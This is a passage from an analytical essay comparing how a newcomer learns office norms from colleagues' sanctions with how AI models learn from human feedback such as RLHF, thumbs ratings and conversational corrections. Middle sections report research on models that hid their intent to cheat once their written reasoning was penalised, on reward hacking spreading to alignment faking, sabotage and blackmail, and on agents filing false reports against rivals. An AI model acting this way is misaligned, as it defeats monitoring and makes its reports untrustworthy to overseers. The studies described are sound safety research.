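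Revenge was probably a major motive. Players who had just lost tokens to punishment spent more on punishing cooperators in the next round. Others may have resented generous players for making them look bad, or disliked anyone who stood out. A generous player couldn't tell these motives apart, because the game didn't reveal who had punished her. She might conclude that the group had a norm against generosity when one free rider was taking revenge. In an office, she could usually see who frowned and give less weight to a frown from someone with a grudge.

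Disapproval that only looks sincere is harder to discount. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, studied this in a wine tasting and in a task where people judged an academic text. Participants who had gone along with the group's opinion under social pressure then publicly criticised the one person who disagreed. Willer and colleagues argue that people do this to make their own conformity look genuine, and a third study found that observers do see enforcement of a norm as a sign of real support for it.

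Suppose everyone in an office secretly dislikes the Friday drinks but teases whoever leaves early. A newcomer hears the teasing, concludes that people care about the drinks, and starts teasing too so that nobody doubts her enthusiasm. The next newcomer then hears teasing from one more person and has more reason to draw the same conclusion.

*The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) simulates such a norm, which a few fanatics support and nearly everyone else opposes. Enforcement didn't spread when agents could see the whole group, but it could start in one place and spread when they saw only their immediate neighbours. A newcomer who knows only her own team has the same limited view.

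False enforcement doesn't always fool people. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan reply in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that audiences are often quick to suspect an enforcer of having something to hide. But punishers can anticipate how others will judge them. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, discuss experiments in which people were more likely to pay to punish a selfish stranger when a future partner was watching. In another experiment they discuss, people punished less when offered a small payment for punishing, perhaps because they didn't want to look greedy. An observer who trusts punishers who give something up to punish may therefore be trusting people who want to impress her.

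### How each view would filter sanctions

The simple reward learner gives most weight to whoever can make her most uncomfortable. If she can tell people apart, she may learn to leave pans only when the manager is out. That protects her from his temper, but it also means she responds most to the people with the most power, whether or not they are fair.

On the message view, the learner asks whether the punisher is trying to teach her something and knows what he is talking about. She can then ignore an outburst of temper and discount self-serving punishment, as Nosenzo and colleagues' participants apparently did. This test fails in the Friday drinks example, because her colleagues want her to think that they care, and it also fails when a sincere teacher is wrong.

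On the evidence view, the learner weighs each sanction by how reliable its source is. In the invented example, if she thinks an authority is 90% likely to be fair, its punishment multiplies the odds that an act is wrong by 5.5. If she thinks the authority is only 10% likely to be fair, the punishment multiplies them by about 1.1. Punishments from 14 or 15 distrusted people, each judging independently, would be as much evidence as a punishment from one trusted person. But people who tease early leavers because everyone else does are not judging independently, so teasing from twenty of them may be little more evidence than teasing from one.

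The learner can find out something about who is reliable even if she has no idea which acts are wrong. Suppose a colleague reacts to nine out of ten pans left in the sink but only one in ten mugs. With the same punishment rates as before, a fair punisher is more than 2,000 times as likely to produce that pattern as a biased one who reacts to 70% of everything. However, a colleague who consistently punished harmless acts and ignored wrong ones would produce the same pattern, so consistency suggests that a punisher is following a rule but not that the rule is good.

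On the enforcement view, a learner looks at whether other people support the punisher. This helps her dismiss a lone bully or someone with a private grudge. It doesn't help her with the Friday drinks, because everyone joins in the teasing. A defender of the view can reply that staying late on Fridays really is the norm there, so she has learned it correctly.

Even with these filters, the newcomer cannot tell from sanctions alone whether a norm is worth having. In Radkani and colleagues' experiments, the participants who kept believing that daxing was harmless had learned this from a source other than the authority's decisions. The newcomer needs similar information about what an act does or what people privately think of it, and she can sometimes get it from within the group. An anonymous poll would show that nobody likes the Friday drinks. In Athens, the students could have learned from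 their own earnings that they would each make 32 tokens per round if everyone in the group contributed everything, instead of 20 if everyone contributed nothing.

This doesn't help when the members sincerely approve of a rule that mistreats outsiders or a minority. To reject such a rule, she needs a standard that the majority doesn't share, and somebody has to choose it, just as developers have to choose whose feedback trains an AI system. That standard can also be mistaken. The young file sharers had an outside standard, and it may only have helped them dismiss a warning about their own behaviour.

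## Whether sanctions teach the norm or only how to avoid them

Even if the newcomer knows that her colleague frowned at the pan, and she trusts his judgement, she can draw different lessons from the frown. She may conclude that leaving pans unwashed is wrong, that she can leave them if she is willing to put up with disapproval, or that nobody must see her do it. She will wash up whichever lesson she learned if a colleague is watching and she has time, but her behaviour will depend on the lesson when she is alone or in a hurry.

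| What she learned | The kitchen is empty | She is late for a meeting | Colleagues stop bothering to frown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving pans is wrong | Washes up | Washes up, or leaves the pan and apologises | Washes up |
| Leaving pans has a price | Leaves the pan | Leaves the pan openly and accepts the frown | Leaves the pan |
| Nobody must see her leave a pan | Leaves the pan | Leaves the pan if she can do it unnoticed | Leaves the pan |

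Suppose she gains *g* by leaving a pan, loses *f* if someone frowns, and expects a frown with probability *p*. If she thinks the act is wrong, she also loses *w* by doing it, whether or not anyone sees. She leaves the pan when

*g* > *pf* + *w*

With *g* = 1, *f* = 5, *p* = 0.3 and *w* = 0, she expects to lose 1.5 by leaving the pan unwashed, which is more than *g*, so she washes up. But if she can reduce the chance of a frown to 0.05 by hiding the pan, with an effort worth 0.5, her expected loss is only 0.75, and she hides it. Raising *f* to 7.5 wouldn't stop her, because her expected loss from hiding the pan would still be only 0.875, but raising *w* to 0.3 would.

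When *w* is zero, the price lesson and the secrecy lesson come from the same calculation. She hides the pan when that's easy and otherwise accepts the frown. A simple reward learner may still wash up in an empty kitchen, but only out of habit, because she hasn't noticed that frowns depend on somebody being there.

### A fine for late parents

A penalty can teach people that an act has a price, even if they used to avoid it for other reasons. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any children whose parents came late. The parents' contract did not mention lateness. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten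 minutes late. At the start of week 17, they dropped the fine without explanation.

| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high when it ended. The fined centres averaged 16.4 late pick-ups a week during the fine and 18.7 afterwards, mostly because lateness took several weeks to rise after the fine began. The average was about 12 a week in the first four weeks of the fine and about 18.5 in the next eight, so ending the fine hardly changed lateness.

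By the formula above, a fine should reduce lateness unless it also lowers some other loss that parents expect. For the parents who started coming late, that other loss must have fallen by more than 10 shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two accounts of which loss fell. In one, it was *w*. Parents had seen the teacher who stayed behind as generous and felt they shouldn't take advantage of her, but once there was a fine, they saw the extra time as a service they could buy.

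In the other account, parents had never thought much about right and wrong. They had feared some worse response, such as the owner excluding their child, and the fine convinced them that 10 shekels was the worst she would do. A learner on the evidence view would reason this way. This account also explains why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, since the parents still knew that the owner was mild. The account based on guilt needs the extra assumption that people go on treating something as a commodity once it has had a price.

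Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either account, but they found some support for the first in another experiment, in which they paid people to take an IQ test. Participants who earned an extra 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than those who got nothing extra, perhaps because a tiny payment made the task seem like a bad bargain instead of an obligation.

The day-care result comes from only ten centres, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. In later survey experiments, people who imagined being in the parents' position said a fine would make them late less often, though their predictions are weaker evidence than the parents' actual behaviour. The label may matter too, and presenting a penalty as a price does not always encourage the act. *Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024) compared two penalties of equal size in an experiment where participants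 could take money from another person. A fee paid beforehand reduced the amount they took, while a fine imposed afterwards had no significant overall effect.

The Haifa parents had no reason to learn to hide their lateness, because the centres routinely recorded who came late, but most offices don't keep similar records about pans.

### Punishment with and without reasons

Developmental psychologists have studied a similar question in families, where parents want children to behave when nobody is watching. From the 1960s on, Martin Hoffman contrasted power assertion, which includes threats, force and the loss of privileges, with induction, in which a parent explains how the child's act affected someone else. Children whose parents relied more on induction tended to show more signs of having adopted their parents' standards, such as guilt after doing wrong. Hoffman thought that an explanation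 directs a child's attention to the person who was hurt, while harsh punishment makes the child think about their own discomfort and the punisher. A child who thinks mainly about the punisher is more likely to learn not to get caught.

Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued in 1994 that no method of discipline works best in every case. They held that a child first has to understand the parent's message correctly and then accept it. Giving reasons can help with both, but a child may not listen to a mild explanation, or may reject one that seems unfair. The message view needs something extra to account for the second step, because a newcomer can understand that her colleague wants the pan washed and still think he has no right to tell her to wash it.

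Reasons plausibly help children adopt a norm, but most of the evidence in this field is correlational, and family studies of this kind can't show how large the effect is. Easygoing children may again account for part of the pattern, and parents choose different responses for different offences. A frown alone gives the newcomer no reason, so she has to supply one herself.

### A penalty on written reasoning

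AI training provides an unusually clear case of sanctions teaching secrecy. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to check how the model reached its result. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model went on cheating but hid its intention, so innocent-looking reasoning was not evidence of honest work. Baker and colleagues recommend against applying strong training pressure directly to a model's written reasoning.

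A model can learn this lesson without any idea that a human is watching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut earns 1 point, mentioning it loses 5, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average because it often fails. A shortcut the model mentions then scores −4, so the unmentioned shortcut scores best and training strengthens it. The newcomer who hid her pan made the same calculation, but she knew she was hiding something, and a model trained this way need not know that it is.

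The person who imposes the penalty may also learn the wrong thing, because unseen violations look the same as compliance. A developer who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working well.

### Rewarding a model for cheating

Training can also reward conduct that developers disapprove of. A model asked to write a program may find a way to pass the automatic tests without solving the problem, and still be rewarded. Researchers call this reward hacking. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when this happens. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises their finding that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to pretend to share their developers' aims, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

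MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a remedy, called inoculation prompting. During training, they added a sentence to the model's instructions that described cheating as acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to broader misconduct.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. To measure misconduct, they combined an automated auditor's ratings with two scenarios, one where the model could blackmail someone to prevent monitoring and one where it could frame a colleague for an offence. Models trained to cheat without the added sentence became clearly more misaligned, while those trained with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

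One would expect this on the message view, because the models received rewards for the same kind of act but with a different explanation of what the reward meant. Suppose the newcomer's manager asks her to leave dirty pans in the sink to test a new dishwasher, then thanks her. She won't conclude that nobody in the office cares about cleanliness, though she might if people thanked her for dirty pans without saying why.

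But another of Jose and Stastny's experiments is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. They first trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model seemed to accept the idea. It described cheating favourably, held to this view when challenged, and approved more of its own cheating. They then put it through the same coding training, but without the added sentence.

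| Preparation for the coding training, in Jose and Stastny | Misalignment score across runs that learned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25–0.36 |
| Documents that presented cheating as acceptable | 0.37–0.55 |

The prepared models ended up more misaligned, even though they had been more willing to call cheating acceptable. Part of the gap existed before the coding training, because the documents had already raised misalignment in the blackmail scenario. The prepared models were still more misaligned when Jose and Stastny excluded that scenario.

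Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. In a further test, they used documents to link reward hacking with ethical reasoning that judges acts by their consequences, and models that then learned to cheat adopted that style of reasoning. The link between cheating and general wickedness is probably already strong in the text that models learn from. A larger set of documents might overcome it, and Jose and Stastny tested only one model on one set of tasks. The difficulty for the message view is that a model's stated interpretation of a reward may not determine what the model learns from it.

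### An explanation that needs no interpretation

Credit assignment may explain the effect of the added sentence more simply. If the instructions already invite cheating, the model cheats because of them, and training puts little pressure on it to change how it behaves elsewhere.

A learner with two options illustrates the idea. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, the push that one rewarded act gives to the learner's preference for it is proportional to

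1 − P(act)

where P(act) is how likely the learner already was to choose it. Suppose a model cheats on 2% of tasks without an invitation and on 90% with one. A rewarded cheat then pushes its preference by 0.98 in the first case and by 0.10 in the second. The learner doesn't have to understand why anyone invited it to cheat. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* explained inoculation in much this way in 2025, as a method that removes the pressure on the model to change.

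Two other findings fit this explanation. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tend to protect better. The prompt may also be unnecessary, since an adapter (a small set of extra weights that supplies the unwanted trait during training) appears to have the same effect in many settings, although it contains no description of the situation for a model to interpret.

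Some of the apparent protection may come from an even cruder process, in which a model that sees the same sentence in every training example can learn to misbehave only when that sentence is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tried sentences unrelated to the misconduct, such as a fact about the planet Venus. In some of their seven set-ups, these sentences also kept a trait from spreading, though in another they made it spread more. They could not say how much of the usual effect this process explains. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that inoculated models had still learned the misconduct, and that instructions resembling those from training could bring it back. A newcomer who had learned this way would behave well in most kitchens but would still misbehave in any that reminded her of the old one.

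But the sentence's content does seem to matter. Anthropic found that irrelevant changes to the instructions had a much smaller effect than asking for the unwanted behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation reduced misconduct in three models from around 7% of responses to 0.2 or 0.3%, and relevant sentences worked better than placebo ones. Some protection remained even when the sentence was present during testing. If the models had merely tied their misconduct to the sentence, its presence should have brought the misconduct back in full.

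This counts against the crudest explanation but not against the one based on credit assignment, because a relevant sentence also prompts the behaviour more strongly. A better test would use two sentences that produce equal amounts of cheating at the start of training, one describing it as acceptable and the other as shameful. If the models learned different things about how to behave elsewhere, the strength of the prompting alone couldn't explain the difference. The test should also use rewards, because Riché and Warncke trained their models on examples of the conduct, and a learner that copies examples may differ from one that tries things and gets rewarded. The basic effect is not fully established either, since Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

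### Sanctions among language-model agents

Agents that have finished training can still receive sanctions from each other. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, built a simulated town where agents could steal, attack each other or set fire to buildings, and others could report them. In some versions, proven crimes led to sanctions, but these had no visible effect on the agents that received them. In one of the studies, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

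That figure mostly describes a single agent, whose prompt had set it up as an offender and which received 54 of the study's 57 sanctions. All the agents also used Grok models, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues chose because a Grok society had been the most violent in an earlier simulation. The result is therefore weak evidence of how language-model agents in general respond to punishment. Sanctions also did not retrain the model, so they could affect an agent only through its memory, which had to compete with its instructions. The offender apparently learned none of the three lessons. But offenders retaliated against the agents that had reported them, which might teach witnesses to keep quiet.

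Sanctions showed some sign of affecting the other agents. When a shared record of every action was available as proof, 92% of reports led to a proven crime, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. Crime was lower with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs, but if the record made no difference, chance would produce a result at least that favourable about 19% of the time. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also designed the system they were testing, though they registered their plans in advance and published the data.

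Sanctions worked better in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), but they did not have to teach the offender anything. Agents competed to market products, run chatbot services or catch fish, under norms stated in their prompts. They could report each other, and the penalty was removal. Half the agents were disposed to misbehave, either because of their prompts or because researchers had trained them on unrelated bad conduct, such as harmful medical advice.

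At first, a single report could remove an agent. Badly behaved agents used false reports to get rid of competitors, and when the misconduct came from training, the mechanism removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot settings. In the fishing setting, the same agents mostly reported real violations, probably because overfishing by others left fewer fish for them. Being willing to enforce a norm is therefore weak evidence that an agent has accepted it. This is a problem for the enforcement view, on which a competent newcomer learns when to sanction, because an agent can learn this and still sanction only when doing so benefits it.

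Ye and Steinhardt got better results by judging agents on their record over time and increasing the penalty for repeated false reports. Their best mechanism removed good agents half as often as the simple one while catching the same share of bad agents. It improved the group by changing who remained. To find out whether a sanctioned agent had learned the norm, researchers would have to let it stay in the group and watch how it behaved when no other agent could report it.

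## The case that human feedback to AI systems is a form of sanction

Pressing the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer expresses disapproval, so it is a sanction in the ordinary sense. There is also a good, though less obvious, case that a model learns from such reactions at least partly the way a newcomer learns a norm. That case depends on how developers use people's judgements to train the model.

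### From comparisons to scores

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's judgements of its outputs and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one of several kinds of training that follow the initial training on text, and according to Lambert it largely affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

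Suppose a user asks for a note to colleagues about dirty pans, and the model writes two drafts. Draft A is friendly, and draft B names the culprit. A rater, someone paid to compare outputs, picks A. The reward model gives each draft a score, *r*, and the gap between the scores predicts the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that the rater picks A is 0.5. It rises to about 0.88 if A scores 2 points higher, and to about 0.98 if A scores 4 points higher. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability. Developers fit the scores by minimising cross-entropy, the measure of error that Vinitsky and colleagues used for their norm classifier. When A scores 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13 if the rater picks A and about 2.13 if the rater picks B.

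In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and usually took three to five seconds to choose the better one. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of a choice never exceeded 95%, however large the gap in scores. The newcomer similarly allows for the possibility that her colleague may be frowning at an email rather than at her.

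The rater who picked draft A didn't state a rule. The choice may have depended on the friendly tone, the missing name, or the length. The reward model therefore has the same attribution problem as the newcomer, and it also has to generalise beyond the drafts that people compared to ones nobody has seen.

This step most resembles the evidence view. Christiano and colleagues treat the score as a hidden factor that explains people's choices and infer it from those choices, much as the newcomer infers a rule from frowns. However, a reward model usually provides a single set of scores that fits the choices well, rather than weighing a list of candidate rules. Christiano and colleagues did fit several reward models and ask people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, but this made learning worse in some tasks.

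A defender of the enforcement view can also cite this step as support, because the scores predict people's approval equally well whether or not those people share a rule.

### Training against the scores

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is close to the simplest form of the reward view, since the language model receives only a score, without the raters' choices or the reasons for them.

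Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used one to prevent the model from exploiting the reward model too heavily. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives the standard objective, which in words is to maximise

average score − β × drift from the starting model

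Drift here is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective multiplies the starting odds of A over B by

e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose the starting model writes the friendly note 10% of the time and the blunt one otherwise, and the friendly note's score is higher by 2. If β is 1, the odds of the friendly note rise by a factor of 7.4, and the trained model writes it 45% of the time. If β is 0.5, it does so 86% of the time, and if β is 2, only 23%. The starting model affects the result much as the newcomer's habits from her last office affect her behavior.

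This formula has the odds form of Bayes' rule, so one could describe even the last step as learning from evidence. But the developers choose β, and it doesn't measure how strong the evidence is.

The reward model also makes up for the scarcity of human reactions. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people judged fewer than 1% of the agent's interactions, but the model predicted scores for all of them. It is as if the newcomer, after a few real frowns, imagined one every time she was about to leave a pan.

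*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that people internalise social penalties, so that they feel shame or guilt at a judgement they only imagine. Adam Smith described this as seeing one's own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator". The paper suggests giving AI something like this ability. An AI system could assign a loss to any act that it predicts a community would judge wrong. A reward model fitted to people's disapproval does roughly that.

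On the enforcement view, a competent member of a group both follows its norms and sanctions other people. RLHF splits these abilities between two models. The language model learns to comply, while the reward model learns to predict approval, and its predictions are then used to reward the language model.

### Thumbs, hearts and silence

Users mostly react to one answer at a time and don't compare two. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, explain why single thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals are enough to train a model. They treat the score of an answer as the log-odds of a thumbs-up:

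P(thumbs-up) = 1/(1 + e^−r)

A score of 2 now means that an answer has an 88% chance of approval, with no need to compare it to a second answer. Jung and colleagues show that training this classifier also reduces the loss in a standard method for learning from comparisons. This classifier resembles the norm classifier more closely than a comparison-based reward model does, because it too estimates how likely a single act is to draw a sanction.

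Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on an even sparser signal. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a message with a heart, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers counted every message without a heart as a negative example and raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% of the training data. Vinitsky and colleagues instead counted every missed chance to punish as approval, but they similarly gave extra weight to rare zaps.

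Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in how often users gave hearts. Han and colleagues then trained the chatbot on these predictions, together with scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested it on live users. With the strongest training, the share of messages that received hearts rose by 28%, from about 0.10% to 0.13%.

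The chatbot also learned, unintentionally, to say goodbye more often. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. After the strongest training, the share of the chatbot's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. A newcomer whose colleagues smiled at her mostly when she left for the day could make the same mistake and start leaving earlier. This kind of misattribution supports the comparison with norm learning, because one would expect it from a learner that sees approval without the reasons for it.

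### Corrections in ordinary conversation

People give far more feedback in words than with buttons. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify user messages from more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of the messages, users retried a request and included some feedback, and in 1.25% they expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages were retries with feedback.

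This matches how people behave, since they seldom praise each other for following a norm. But the category also includes users who only clarified what they wanted, so not all of these messages expressed disapproval.

Jin and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems. Simulated users pointed out which step seemed wrong but didn't give the right answer. The model rewrote each solution using the complaint, then learned to prefer its rewrite to the original. Its average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Such a complaint gives about as much help as a frown clearly aimed at a particular mistake. It can therefore teach a learner that already knows enough to fix the mistake once it has been pointed out.

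*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates evaluation from correction in users' reactions to an agent's work. "Thanks, looks good" only evaluates the work, while "you should have checked the file first" also suggests a change. A judge model reads each reaction, votes on whether it shows approval, and writes a hint if the reaction contains a usable correction. The agents are trained on both because corrections are more informative but less frequent than evaluations. With simulated users, the agents adapted to individual preferences in about ten sessions.

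Purchases can supply the evaluation instead. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), training an agent on users' purchases improved its recommendations, and training it on what they said improved how it handled their concerns. A purchase is closer to ordinary conduct than to a sanction, but on the evidence view, a learner would use both conduct and sanctions.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use corrections in a way that resembles the message view. After a reply, they show the same model the user's next message and ask it to use the message as guidance. They then calculate, for each word or part of a word in the original reply,

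signal = log [P(word, given the next message) / P(word, without it)]

Training makes words with a positive signal more likely and words with a negative signal less likely. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received strongly negative signals. When the user changed the subject, the signals were close to zero.

The method depends on asking the model to use the message as guidance. If the model only had to predict which email came before the complaint, "Hey" would become more likely, because informal emails draw such complaints. The method works because the model treats the complaint as an expression of what the user wanted. The model also does some of the attribution by linking the disapproval to particular words.

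Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 real conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. For comparison, they trained it on 14,000 conversations picked at random.

| Test, in Kleine Buening and colleagues | Before training | Conversations rich in feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General quality of answers | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
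| Following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding requests | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they are larger when the conversations contain more feedback, which suggests that the gains come from users' reactions. However, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that using the content of feedback, as well as whether it was positive or negative, helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

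A correction also doesn't show how widely it applies, just as the newcomer doesn't know whether a frown expresses an office rule or one colleague's taste. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides each user message into parts and asks whether every fully valid answer to the original request must satisfy each part. A factual correction passes this test, so it changes the model's default behaviour. A request for an analogy about kitchens doesn't pass, so a second component learns to suggest such additions only where they fit. The model learns nothing from a request for an unrelated poem.

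### Gaps that no written objective covers

The argument so far is a comparison of mechanisms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the law and economics of contracts to give a more general reason to expect AI systems to need something like norms.

Suppose a seller agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Nobody can foresee every case, and writing down even the foreseeable ones takes effort. Some terms are impossible to check, and people sometimes leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Designers of reward functions face similar limits, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in specifying rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models,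 for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible input-output pair.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because people fill those gaps from outside the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract also didn't mention vases would walk around it, because she knows that if she broke it she could lose money, her job or her reputation, and would feel ashamed.

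A fixed rule about vases wouldn't be enough. If the boxes hold equipment for badly injured patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. The worker needs to predict what the people around her would sanction, and according to this argument, an AI system needs the same ability. RLHF provides some of this ability, because the raters who compare two outputs bring expectations that no developer wrote down, and the reward model extends those expectations to new cases.

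Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves distinguish learning norms from learning preferences, because preferences belong to individuals while norms emerge from how a group behaves. A critic could therefore say that RLHF, which records what individual raters prefer, isn't norm learning.

One reply is that people's preferences already incorporate norms. A rater might enjoy the note that names the culprit but still reject it, knowing that an office would disapprove. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that preferences about such acts partly reflect the reactions people expect from their community. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) also reports that some behavioural economists think what researchers call a preference may indirectly capture perceived norms and duties.

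Leibo and colleagues argue that raters can work more like jurors than voters, because companies can tell them to apply detailed guidelines on the company's behalf rather than express their own preferences. Raters then judge what is acceptable under a common standard, which is closer to enforcing a norm than to stating a personal preference. The standard is unwritten only for the model, which sees the results of the raters' choices but not the guidelines.

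Another difficulty is that feedback may not fill most of the gaps. Leibo and colleagues point out that language models already get a good deal of common sense from text, for example that a stray phone probably belongs to someone and a sweet wrapper doesn't. A robot controlled by such a model might well avoid the vase before anyone had sanctioned it. But the newcomer also arrives with norms from earlier kitchens, and her colleagues' reactions show her which of those norms apply in this one. Feedback could likewise show a model which of the norms it learned from text apply where it is being used.

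### Sanctions in both directions

Leibo and colleagues want communities to teach AI systems directly by sanctioning them, which they call unidirectional sanctioning. They consider a "sanction now" button but think it would miss too much. They would prefer a system that detects approval and disapproval in what people write, in whether they break off a conversation, and in moderators' records of past bans. It would also observe people sanctioning each other, so it could learn from their mistakes as well as its own.

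Correcting AI systems raises problems familiar from human groups. Everyone in a community benefits if its shared chatbot behaves well, but each member would rather leave the correcting to others. Some sanctioners also can't be trusted. In 2016, a group of users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to use offensive language, and Tay had no way to judge their credibility. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a system could learn a new norm immediately but not act on it until the norm had passed safety tests.

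In bidirectional sanctioning, the AI also sanctions people. It might explain what polite language looks like, or mildly rebuke someone who asks how to bully a friend. Leibo and colleagues think this already happens, because chatbots challenge users' assumptions and refuse requests, and some users experience a refusal as disapproval. On the enforcement view, sanctioning people brings a model closer to being a full member of a group.

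People can also learn norms from a chatbot's silence. If a user sends a companion chatbot extremist jokes to see how it reacts, and it doesn't object, the user may conclude that such jokes are acceptable. Leibo and colleagues therefore think companion chatbots should sometimes mildly sanction their users. They worry more about who would decide what chatbots object to. For example, a government could legally require every chatbot to sanction impolite speech. Leibo and colleagues think this would seem dystopian in a liberal democracy, though perhaps not in every society.

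## Where the comparison between human feedback and sanctions fails

A newcomer to an office learns from her colleagues' disapproval, and a language model in training learns from the disapproval of raters at an AI company. The newcomer can see who disapproves, belongs to the office, and keeps learning after her first week. The model has none of these advantages, but it starts with far more knowledge of norms than she has, and its developers may also give it written rules.

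### Feedback on request

The colleague frowns at the pan because it bothers him, while a rater chooses between two answers because a company has asked and paid for a choice. The usual procedure, as Lambert and colleagues describe it, pools such choices from many crowdworkers into one reward model, so the signal is much denser than the one the newcomer gets.

Suppose raters pick the more acceptable of two drafts 75% of the time. Each choice then triples the odds that the chosen draft is more acceptable. A frown in the office multiplied the odds of a rule by 10, but nine in ten violations drew no frown, and each of those silences lowered the odds a little. On average, measured by the logarithms of these factors, one comparison provides about as much evidence as four violations that colleagues witnessed, so the newcomer could make up the difference by watching for longer.

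The form of the question matters more than the amount of feedback. A colleague who takes the trouble to object shows that he cares, but a rater has to choose even when she doesn't. Comparisons also don't show where acceptable behavior ends. If two drafts of a note about dirty pans both name the culprit, one of them in bold, the rater will probably prefer the draft without bold. That draft then gets the higher score, although the office would disapprove of both. Because only the gap between scores affects the predicted choice, no particular score means "unacceptable".

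This difference is the easiest to remove. Developers can change what they ask raters, for instance by letting them reject both drafts. Developers also already train models on thumbs-down ratings and complaints, which people give one answer at a time and often without being asked.

### Private tastes and shared standards

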